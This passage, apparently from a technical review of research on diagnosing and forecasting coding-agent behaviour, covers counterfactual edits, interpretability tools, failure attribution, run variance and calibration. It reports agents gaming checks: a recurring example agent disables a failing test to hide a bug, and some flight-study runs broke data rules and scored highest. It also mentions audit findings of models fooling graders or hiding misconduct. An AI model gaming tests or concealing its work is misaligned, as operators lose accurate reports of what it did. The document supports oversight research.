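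The researchers rely on the measured effects of the edits rather than on CHIVE's written explanations, many of which are probably incomplete or partly wrong. From each investigation they took up to four claims that a given edit would change the behaviour's rate by at least 30 points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the rest. This gap makes wrong labels from sampling noise less likely, but it also excludes moderate effects that an operator may well meet. The researchers also filtered out vague mechanisms, edits that changed several things at once, and results that did not reproduce.

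### Activation-reading tools against a plain reading of the transcript

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test activation oracles, NLAs and sparse autoencoders. A predictor agent read the transcript and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some versions it could also call one of these tools up to five times. It could not edit the prompt or the activations, because that would amount to running the experiment it was supposed to predict.

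The table gives results for 1,294 claims about Gemma-3-27B. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Predictor agent | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With NLA | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
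| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on the transcript for any predictor, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same with Qwen3-8B as the target, with more tool calls, and after another model had optimised the prompts and settings overnight. All the researchers were at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and Anthropic uses such tools in its own audits, so they had no obvious interest in a negative result.

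The tools did change the predictors' answers. Their outputs usually included descriptions of both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever a statement that one caused the other. A judge found an explicit causal statement in the NLA outputs for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues were common and mostly repeated information already in the transcript. In one case, a user asked about streamers' goals without naming a channel, and Gemma called a tool with the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The NLA output described Gemma as thinking of famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would have no effect.

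These tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to hide a secret or an odd habit. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves something in the activations that looks out of place, such as a word that never appears in the conversation. When behaviour occurs naturally, its cause is usually part of the prompt, so nothing in the activations looks out of place.

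### Do the results apply to Anthropic's audits?

In a summary of the work, Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons not to assume the result applies directly to the audits in Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. Most CHIVE behaviours are simple, like a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, and a model may have a more distinct representation of something like fooling a grader. Auditors also focus on unusually specific or surprising tool outputs, which may carry more information than the average one. Many system-card findings are about what the model believed, for instance that it knew its cleanup code was hiding misconduct, whereas CHIVE is about what would change the model's behaviour.

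The last reason is only partly convincing, as the researchers point out. A finding that the model considered a permissions bypass legitimate is reassuring only if the model would have refrained had it considered the bypass illegitimate, and that is a counterfactual claim. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive until someone tests them by intervention. They also note that most system-card case studies don't report what a reader would have concluded from the transcript alone.

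Karvonen and colleagues tested another defence of the tools, that they suggest causes nobody would have thought of. They used four published NLA case studies, including the one in which a model answered an English-speaking user in Russian. They gave older Claude models a description of each behaviour without its cause and asked for five guesses. The published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts for every case. If that holds generally, operators will find it easier to list plausible causes than to pick the right one.

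An explanation can go through the same kind of test before anyone reads it. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) had a language model explain the moves of game-playing programs, split each draft into separate claims, and tested doubtful ones by editing the game state and running the program again. To score the finished explanation, another model derived predictions from it and checked them against the program's actual moves. The predictions were right 46% of the time, compared with 20% for the best alternative method and 18% when the model was asked to reflect on its own draft. These tests take much less computation than they would with a coding agent, because the game-playing program answers an edited state with a single move.

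### Training models to predict the effect of an edit

The measured effects can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues showed a model its own transcript and a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. They used about 37,000 examples for Qwen3-8B and 40,000 for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which had investigated itself.

Both models became much better at predicting their own behaviour. They also improved on conversations from a different source and on planted hints, although the training had not targeted hints. On the held-out claims, both scored within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts.

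Their yes-or-no answers were less accurate. When a user's opinion had changed its verdict, the trained 397B model identified this influence in only 11% of cases. For hints on quiz questions, the figure was 45%. The trained 8B model identified 83% of the quiz hints that had changed its answer, but also wrongly flagged 53% of those that hadn't.

A model might predict its own behaviour well because it has some access to its own workings, or because it has learned how models like it tend to behave. To separate these explanations, the study trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other predicted its own. But an earlier study with the same pair found an advantage for self-prediction in hint experiments, so the question remains open. So far, an operator has little reason to prefer the agent's own prediction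 to that of another capable model.

Explanations of behaviour in a model's own words are closer to what operators want, but training models to write them gave mixed results. The explanations helped weaker models predict the effects of edits but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were confident about specific causes and often wrong.

### Resuming a long run from a chosen step

CHIVE worked with prompts of at most 8,000 characters and replies of at most 500 tokens. But a coding agent may take a hundred steps, and the suspected cause may be an error message that appeared at step 40. If the operator restarts the agent from the beginning, that message may never appear. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026), a paper on managing what agents keep in their context, notes that a full rerun is also expensive and that later steps can diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. It therefore keeps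 everything before the chosen decision fixed, edits only the model's input at that point, and samples the decision with both the original and the edited input.

Sampling one decision requires only the text. To find out how the run would have ended, the operator has to restore whatever the agent was working on and let it continue. Version control can restore the files it tracks, but it can't restore a database or a running server, or recall an email the agent has sent. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as limits on this kind of test.

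A snapshot can be incomplete even when every run restored from it behaves the same way. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a test on 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed script, used in place of a model, continued from each state. Five copies of each snapshot behaved identically, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The snapshots had not recorded the original run's position in its sequence of random numbers. Once that position was also restored, all 24 matched. An operator should therefore compare a restored run with the original, since copies can all share the same mistake.

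The final grade was the same in every case, because the script retried failed calls until they succeeded. Nobody has measured whether such differences would change what a real model does. Exact replay may also be impossible with a model on someone else's servers. In a very small check, Pakhomov and Nijkamp sent identical requests to a hosted model again with the same random seed, and none of the four comparable replies matched. Without exact replay, the operator has to compare rates over many continuations, as in a test from the start.

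Pakhomov and Nijkamp sort edits to an agent's history into four kinds, which could look like this in the discount example:

| Edit | Example |
|---|---|
| Repair an earlier error | Correct the agent's misreading of the changelog |
| Attribute the same words to a different source | Move "this check is obsolete" from the agent's notes to a tool result |
| Substitute neutral material of the same length | Replace 20 turns of failed debugging with 20 uneventful ones |
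| Insert an error | Add an outdated changelog entry to a run in which the agent repaired the code |

The source of a statement can strongly affect how a model responds to it. In a 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, described by Pakhomov and Nijkamp, models were 23 to 93 points more likely to explicitly correct a false claim when it came from a user, a tool or memory than when the same words appeared as their own earlier thought.

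Editing an agent's history can make it inconsistent with the project's files. Suppose the agent misread the changelog at step 5 and so deleted the discount specification. If the operator corrects the misreading in the history but doesn't restore the specification, the agent resumes with a history that doesn't match the files. That test measures only the effect of changing the history. To measure the full effect of the mistake, the operator has to resume from before step 5 or repair both the history and the files.

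Damaged files alone can greatly reduce an agent's success. ChainSWE, a 2026 benchmark, has coding agents fix several bugs one after another. Agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from a correct version of the project, and 36.5% when they started from the results of their own earlier work.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

After a failed run, an operator may not know what cause to suspect. Researchers have tried to automate the search for the decisive error, usually defined as the earliest step that, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. The main score is step accuracy, the share of runs in which a method's answer exactly matches the step labeled as the error in the benchmark.

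Early results were poor. On the first major benchmark, Who&When (2025), the best automated method found the right step only 14.2% of the time, but the right agent in a team 53.5% of the time, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026). *FALAT* (June 2026) reported 29.1% on the benchmark's harder, hand-crafted part. *DeFA* (2026), which traces where each step got its information and what it affected, has since reached 52.7% on Who&When with the model GLM-5.2.

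On a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, *DeFA* identified the right step in 80.3% of text-only runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's 12,326 failed runs were made by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. The labels therefore have a causal basis that a human annotator's opinion lacks, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one, and a natural failure may have no single decisive step. *DeFA* also identified the type of error in only 34% to 41% of these runs, so it often found the right step without correctly classifying the error.

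Neither benchmark is specific to coding. Who&When is also small and old. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) counts 184 failed runs in it, all by agents using GPT-4o. RootSE covers coding agents, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls it the first benchmark of this kind. Its transcripts also contain long, repetitive code, which makes the task harder. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) lists several tools for the same problem, including TrajAudit, which starts from the output of the failed tests and works towards the decisive step.

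Labels can also reward the wrong skill. According to a 2026 analysis by Naagarajan and Streif, always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing benchmarks. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, who cite that analysis, scored diagnoses by rerunning the agent. Their 62 failed runs come from a simulated back office where agents issue refunds and handle product recalls. A diagnosing model reads a failed run, then picks one step and a replacement action. The researchers restore the simulation to just before that step, carry out the replacement and let the original agent finish, five times. They also replay the agent's original action five times, as a placebo:

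Causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action

The placebo is necessary because agents often recover without help. When the researchers restarted runs at random steps with the original action, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that redoing one step also redraws every random choice after it. So a fix that appears to work in one replay may have succeeded by chance.

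In one item, an agent failed because its email to a customer left something out. Nine of the 13 models chose to rewrite that email, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded in at least four of five continuations, compared with one of five with the original email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the refund, which came one step before the email. The agent then succeeded in none of five continuations, compared with three of five with the original refund.

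Grok 4.7 scored highest on causal repair, with 51.3 points. GPT-6 Astra scored 42.9 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 36.1, but the Claude models ran below their maximum reasoning effort, and no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. There were five failures that no model repaired. Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to intervene at the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points, so picking the last step, a shortcut that works on labelled benchmarks, doesn't work here.

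Hindsight helped Sol. It scored 45.2 points when it read finished runs and knew they had failed, but 30.6 when it watched the same runs as they happened, with one chance to intervene. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference.

A successful fix doesn't prove that the diagnosis was correct. In the discount example, making the agent read a current specification just before the edit might lead it to repair the pricing code, even if the line about broken tests had prompted the original edit. To find out whether that line was the cause, the operator still has to remove it and run the agent again.

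### Why methods for single predictions fit transcripts poorly

Before language-model agents, researchers often explained a model's output by scoring how much each part of the input had contributed. SHAP, a widely used method, borrows the Shapley value from game theory. Let N be the set of n input features and v(S) the model's output when it receives only the features in S. The score of feature i is

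φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. This averages how much the output changes when i joins the others, over all the orders in which the features could arrive.

The calculation suits a spam filter, which gives one score to one fixed email. For a coding agent, each v(S) is a rate that takes many runs to estimate, and even a 20-line instruction file has more than a million subsets. Practical versions of SHAP sample the subsets, but a deeper problem remains because later parts of a transcript depend on earlier ones. If a method hides the error message from step 10 but keeps the agent's reply to it at step 11, it creates a history that could never have occurred. If it instead lets the agent continue from step 10, the remaining features change.

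*From Features to Actions* (Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues, 2026) applied SHAP to a simplified description of agent runs. A model checked each of 50 airline customer-service runs for six kinds of fault, such as losing track of the state of a booking. The researchers then fitted a simple statistical model to predict success from those faults, and used SHAP to estimate how much each fault influenced the predictions. Losing track of the state was among the most influential faults, appearing in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones. Faulty tool use was also influential, but was more common in the successful runs.

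The scores show which faults are associated with failure across many runs, but Chaduvula and colleagues acknowledge that they don't show what made a particular run fail. The scores also describe the statistical model rather than the agent, so the experiment can't show how well SHAP would work on the agent's own input. Chaduvula and colleagues prefer to have a model check each transcript for faults. That can locate a fault in a particular run, but as Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue, reading a finished transcript can't establish whether the fault caused the failure or merely accompanied it.

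## How much an agent's behaviour varies when the same task is repeated

An agent can behave differently each time it runs the same task, which is why counterfactual tests compare rates. This variation also limits what an operator can predict. An agent that repaired the pricing code on Monday may comment out the failing check on Tuesday, even with the same model, files and instructions. Researchers measure the variation by running the same agent on the same task many times.

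### Where the variation comes from

Some of the variation is deliberate. For each token, the model computes a score zᵢ for every candidate in its vocabulary, and the decoder converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the decoder favours high scores. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a customer-service agent with four possible next actions, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

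| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At temperature 1, the same customer message leads to an escalation in about one run in five. As the temperature approaches zero, the highest-scoring token gets nearly all the probability. The formula is undefined at a temperature of exactly zero, so at that setting software simply picks the highest-scoring token every time.

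The scores can also change slightly between runs. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. With four significant digits, (1000 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 1000, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 1000 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 1001. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and according to *LLM-42* (2026), the order of addition depends on the batch size. The same request can therefore produce slightly different scores depending on how busy the service is. If two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one scores higher.

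*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) credits the company Thinking Machines Lab with identifying this in 2025 as the main reason that served models' outputs vary at temperature zero. The type of chip and the number format also affect the output. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports sending thousands of requests to OpenAI's API with fixed seeds, the numbers that start the random-number generator. The outputs still differed, but only at a few token positions.

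Rare differences matter more for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent writes much more text. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of changing, the probability of at least one change in a run of 20,000 tokens would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

The files and services around the agent can change too. A package may have a new release, a web request may time out, or an earlier run may have left a file behind. Even changes that are irrelevant to the task can affect whether the agent completes it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe et al., 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer, making cosmetic changes to the desktop between attempts. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three attempts fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. GPT-5's share fell by less, which could be due to chance, and Kimi 2.5's hardly changed.

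An early difference between runs can grow because each token becomes part of the context for everything that follows. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give an example in which Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in Django. Two runs at temperature zero began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code." The first run searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and broke the program. The second searched a whole directory and fixed the bug.

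One pair of runs can't show that the wording decided the outcome, because the runs could also have diverged at many later points. Researchers would have to continue each version many times from token 94 to find out. But runs do tend to diverge early. With one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median pair of runs first differed at token 5, about 0.5% of the way through.

### What temperature zero does and doesn't fix

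Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draws, but numerical differences and the changing environment can still make runs differ. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) warns that many test suites and automated graders are built on the false assumption that a temperature of zero makes output repeatable. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, this setting only delayed the first difference between DeepSWE-preview's runs from token 5 to token 56.

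*WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-development agents, compared two setups that differed only in a simulated user who stepped in after a failed first attempt, so the first attempts should have matched. Even at temperature zero, the first attempt passed in one setup and failed in the other on 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%). With a second model, this happened on 104 of 820 tasks (12.7%).

Temperature zero can also make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2 did about equally well at both. Operators can't always choose the temperature. GPT-5's API, for example, requires it to be 1.

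Whoever runs the model can make its output more repeatable by forcing the same order of addition whatever the batch size. This slows the server down, so *LLM-42* proposes enforcing repeatable output only for the requests that need it, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues combined a fixed order of addition with temperature zero on three open-weight models. The share of tasks completed in all three attempts rose from 12.5% to 18.0% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 20.5% for UI-TARS-1.5, but fell from 22.2% to 16.6% for Qwen-3VL-8B. Qwen-3VL-8B may have done worse because always taking the top-scoring token makes a model repeat the same bad choice in every attempt.

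All three models still succeeded in some attempts at the same task and failed in others. The remaining variation probably came from the desktop environment, whose timing and contents the researchers had not fixed.

### Measuring consistency with pass^k

Most benchmarks report pass@1, the chance that one run succeeds. A second measure, pass^k, is the chance that k runs on the same task all succeed. If pᵢ is the agent's probability of success on task i, and there are N tasks, then

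pass@1 = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢ  and  pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ pᵢᵏ

A third measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Two imaginary agents with the same pass@1 show how much it can hide:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.8 on every task | 1 on 80% of tasks, 0 on the rest |
| pass@1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| pass^5 | 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33 | 0.8 |
| pass@5 | 1 − 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.9997 | 0.8 |
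| Chance that two runs on one task end the same way | 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 | 1 |

Agent B is more predictable because one run on a task shows how every later run on it will end. For Agent A, an operator's best forecast is always success, which will be wrong a fifth of the time no matter how many runs they have watched. Agent B's failures are also easier to investigate because the operator can reproduce them at will and needs only one rerun to check whether a change to the input has fixed one.

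This advantage applies only to tasks the operator has already tried. On a new task, both agents have an 80% chance of success unless the operator can tell which tasks Agent B will fail. Agent A may be more useful to an operator who can check the results and try again, judging by its pass@5.

Every real agent falls between these two extremes, because pass^k can't be lower than (pass@1)ᵏ or higher than pass@1. To estimate it from m runs, c of which succeeded, researchers calculate the share of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes:

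C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For 8 successes in 10 runs and k = 5, this gives 56/252, or 0.22. Raising the observed 0.8 to the fifth power would give 0.33, but that method overestimates pass^k on average. Consistency between runs is also only one aspect of what Rabanser and colleagues (2026) argue a single success rate hides.

### Ten runs of a 500-task benchmark

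Bjarnason and colleagues combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and ran each of the six resulting agents on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 runs. An agent's best and worst scores out of ten differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported gain of two or three points from a single attempt at the benchmark may be luck.

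The formula for the size of a counterfactual test also applies to benchmark scores. If an agent's score has a standard deviation of σ across attempts at the benchmark, detecting a gain of δ takes roughly 16σ²/δ² attempts per agent. The median σ was 1.5 points, so detecting a two-point gain takes about 9 attempts and detecting a one-point gain takes about 36. Each attempt covers 500 tasks, so detecting the one-point gain takes about 18,000 runs per agent.

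On individual tasks, the agents were more like Agent B than Agent A. In one harness, Devstral-2 had a pass@1 of 63.5% and a pass^5 of 49.1%. If all tasks had been equally hard, its pass^5 would have been only 0.635⁵, or about 10%. DeepSWE-preview, a weaker model, had a pass@1 of 34.4% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. Both agents must therefore have nearly always solved many of the tasks and nearly always failed others.

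Some of this consistency may come from memorised solutions. According to *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after an audit found faulty tests and evidence that leading models had memorised the benchmark's solutions. The paper does not indicate that the audit covered the models in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, but those models could also have memorised the solutions, which are public.

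### Current models on new tasks

Vrdoljak and colleagues, who work for Toptal's network of freelance experts, ran seven current models five times on each of 100 new tasks in October 2026. Engineers wrote the tasks, and graders gave partial credit. The table shows the four highest-scoring models.

| Model | Average score | Runs with full credit | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times | Typical standard deviation within a task |
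|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% | 47 | 9 | 13.6 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% | 36 | 15 | 7.3 points |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% | 25 | 1 | 16.9 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% | 9 | 1 | 11.0 points |

If full credit counts as success, the three middle columns are pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5. The gap in average score between Opus and Astra could be due to chance. But Opus fully solved more tasks at least once, while Astra repeated its successes more often. An operator who runs an agent once and can't easily check the result has reason to prefer Astra's consistency.

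Fable had the steadiest overall score of the seven models but the largest variation within tasks. Both can be true because independent variations largely cancel out in an average. If 100 tasks each vary independently by about 17 points, their average varies by only 17/√100, or 1.7 points. Podivilov and colleagues found the same pattern when they ran GLM-5.1 five times on their benchmark. Its overall score had a standard deviation of 0.94 on a 100-point scale, yet 16 of the 32 scenarios passed in some runs and failed in others. *SWE-agent* (2024) reported six GPT-4 runs that each solved about 18% of tasks but together solved 32.67%. A stable leaderboard score is therefore poor evidence that an agent will behave the same way each time it repeats an operator's task.

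The figures for current models probably understate consistency in ordinary work, because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that these models find hard. But they also discarded and repeated runs that reached a step or token limit, including 27 by Opus and 55 by Gemini, which tends to overstate consistency because it removed some of those models' failures. They ran the models on HUD, an outside evaluation platform, rather than in the vendors' own coding products, so the results may not apply to Claude Code or Codex.

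### Fifty-two runs of one task

An operator usually cares about one project rather than an average over hundreds. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents the single task of improving a program that predicts which US flights will leave late. They tested the result on a million flights that the agents never saw. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen late flight above a randomly chosen one that left on time. The starting program scored 0.7148.

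Six pairings of three harnesses with two open-weight models ran 52 times each. Among runs that followed the rules, the pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095. The typical standard deviation within a pairing was 0.0107, so scores varied more between repeats of the same pairing than average scores did between pairings.

When the researchers compared two harnesses on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the worse harness appeared better in 28% to 44% of comparisons. To tell reliably which harness was better, an operator would need about 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model. Switching to a larger model produced a clearer gain of 0.0091, but with one run of each, the smaller model still did better 28% of the time.

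Every run that followed the rules improved on the starting program, so an operator could safely have forecast an improvement, but not its size. The improvement shrank to about a third of its original size when the researchers tested the programs on flights from the following year. Since the models ran on hosted services, the measured variation includes the effects of any changes the providers made during the study.

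Ten of the 312 runs broke the task's rules about data. Five trained on a labelled file that the agents were allowed to use only for evaluation, and five calculated features from the whole batch of flights they were scoring. The seven highest-scoring runs in the study were all among these ten.

A few trial runs can easily miss behaviour this rare. In the worst pairing, 5 of 52 runs broke the rules. At that rate, three trial runs would show no violations 74% of the time. Even 52 runs without a violation would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%. Likewise, an operator who has seen an agent behave well three times knows very little about whether it occasionally disables a test.

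### The same tools with different arguments

Runs can differ in the tools an agent calls or in the arguments it passes to them, such as a file name or a search term. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) measured these two differences separately. Six models each performed 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting, ten times per task at temperature 1. The simulated tools always gave the same answer to the same call, so any variation had to start with the model.

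For two runs, the similarity of their tool sequences is

1 − d / L

where d is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one sequence into the other, and L is the length of the longer one. Argument consistency at each step is the number of arguments that both runs share divided by the number of different arguments in either. The average was 0.87 for tool sequences and 0.69 for arguments, so agents tended to follow the same procedure but fill in the details differently.

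The agents were less accurate when the order of their tool calls varied between runs. They were correct 90.2% of the time on the task and model combinations with the most consistent sequences, and 61.2% of the time on the rest. Differences in the arguments of those calls didn't predict failure, perhaps because many were harmless, such as "Alice" in one run and "alice" in the next.

That result may not hold for coding agents, whose most important choices are often in the arguments. Suppose two runs on the discount task go like this:

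| Step | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the pricing code | Read the pricing code |
| 2 | Edit the pricing code to apply the discount | Edit the test file to disable the check |
| 3 | Run the tests | Run the tests |

The tool sequences are identical, so their similarity is 1. Argument consistency is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67, close to the average Yagubyan found. An operator could not tell from either score that one run had fixed the bug and the other had hidden it.

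About 60% of the first differences between runs appeared in the first two steps. Yagubyan suggests that a monitor could catch most variation by checking only those steps, but the tasks were short. Even the hard ones averaged three tool calls, so the first two steps made up most of the run. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are also old.

### Attempts to make agents more consistent

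Better instructions produced the clearest improvement. Yagubyan found that argument consistency was lower on deliberately vague tasks (0.52) than on specific ones (0.72). Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues tested this by rewriting the desktop tasks' instructions to include what counted as success.

| Model | pass@1, original → clarified | pass^3, original → clarified |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% → 68.1% | 45.4% → 57.6% |
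| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.2% → 73.1% | 61.2% → 67.3% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 50.8% → 55.5% | 35.7% → 38.2% |

The gap between the two measures also narrowed with GPT-5 and Claude, which means these agents became more consistent as well as more successful. It widened slightly with Kimi. The researchers took the clarifications from the scripts that graded the tasks, so the gains are probably larger than an operator could expect from trying to write more clearly.

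Fixing the agent's plan helped much less. Each of the three open-weight models wrote a plan once and followed it in every attempt, under deterministic settings (temperature zero and a fixed order of addition). Compared with ordinary sampling, pass^3 rose from 12.5% to 18.8% for OpenCUA and from 15.2% to 16.9% for UI-TARS-1.5, and stayed about the same for Qwen-3VL-8B. Nearly all of OpenCUA's gain came from the deterministic settings, and UI-TARS-1.5 did better with those settings alone than with the plan added. When the researchers started from the clarified instructions and refined plans over two rounds, pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1% for GPT-5 but ended slightly lower for Claude.

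Another approach is to give the agent fixed facts about the code. *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding comments that listed which functions call each other and which classes inherit from which. Codex then saw these links whenever it searched the files. On medium-sized projects, the comments roughly halved the variance between runs and raised pass@1 by 3.4 points, but used about 10% more input tokens. Halving the variance reduces the standard deviation by only about 30%, so a good deal of variation remained. More detailed comments brought diminishing returns. In a pilot test, the agent rarely used an optional tool that provided the same kind of information.

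More reasoning may also make agents more reliable. *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (Mehta, 2026) studied 90 builds of the same web application from one detailed specification. With Claude Opus 4.7, raising the reasoning effort by one level increased the share of builds that worked perfectly the first time from 5 of 18 to 16 of 18, and raised costs by 9% to 29%. Giving the agent a tool for testing the application in a browser raised costs by 42% to 68% without making it more reliable, largely because most failures occurred in installing and deploying the application.

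Higher reasoning effort did not always produce better builds. When Mehta added a one-paragraph request for attractive design, only 1 of 6 builds was perfect at the higher effort level, the same as at the lower one. The earlier set, in which 16 of 18 builds were perfect at higher effort, had included builds with a much longer prompt making the same request. Mehta ran the short-prompt builds later and did not assign conditions at random, so something other than the paragraph may have caused the drop. All the builds were of one application, so it is hard to say how far either result generalizes.

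An operator can also let the runs vary and choose among the results. In the flight-delay study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka calculated the effect of making three attempts, rejecting any that broke the rules, and keeping the best of the rest. The median score rose by 0.0081 compared with a single attempt. The low end of the scores rose the most, with the 5th percentile going from 0.7220 to 0.7355 and the 95th from 0.7587 to 0.7641. The order of the steps matters because an operator who picked the highest score before checking the rules would tend to pick the runs that had cheated.

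### Consistently wrong

An operator can't use any of these measures of consistency to judge whether the agent's usual behaviour is right. Agent B, for example, fails a fifth of its tasks every time. An agent that disables the discount check in 20 of 20 runs is predictable, but it leaves its operator with a broken pricing program.

Vrdoljak and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five runs of a task about how cancelling a job in a queueing library should affect its outcome. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a much weaker model overall, averaged 75.6% on the same task. An operator who repeated the task with Opus would have had no successful run to compare with the failures. Trying another model would have helped there, but not on the hardest task in the benchmark, an addition to a compiler, where all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. Even when several runs or models agree,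 an operator needs a check that doesn't depend on them, such as a test that the agent can't edit or a person who knows what the program should do.

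## Forecasting what an agent will do on tasks it has not yet seen

Repeated runs show how an agent behaves on a task the operator already has, but operators more often want to know about a task the agent has never attempted. Before handing over the discount bug, an operator might ask whether the agent will fix it, how it will go about the work, how often similar agents disable tests across a thousand such jobs, or whether the agent's next edit will be to the test file. These are four different forecasts, and evidence for one may be useless for another. For example, an agent that works in a consistent way can still fail unpredictably, and even a precise failure rate doesn't identify which run will fail.

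### Whether it will succeed

The simplest forecast of success is the agent's past success rate on similar tasks. To improve on it, the operator needs a way to tell which tasks the agent will solve. The easiest method to try is asking the agent how confident it is.

That confidence can be good in two ways. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the frequency of success, so an agent that says 80% on many tasks should solve about 80% of them. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. To measure calibration, researchers sort N tasks into bins by stated confidence and compute

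Calibration error = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

where bin b holds n_b tasks with an average confidence of c̄_b, and the agent solved a share ȳ_b of them. The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, here comparing successes with failures and counting ties as half. The Brier score reflects both properties:

Brier score = (1/N) Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

where cᵢ is the confidence on task i and yᵢ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower is better. Suppose three agents each solve 14 of 20 tasks:

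| What the agent says | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% on every task | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 99% on the 14 it solves, 90% on the 6 it fails | 0.277 | 1.00 | 0.243 |
| 90% on ten tasks (solves 9), 50% on the other ten (solves 5) | 0 | 0.74 | 0.170 |

The agent that always predicts a 70% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help its operator decide which results to check. The agent that gives 99% for its successes and 90% for its failures separates them perfectly, but an operator who trusted the 90% estimates would accept six failures. The third agent's estimates are the most useful without adjustment.

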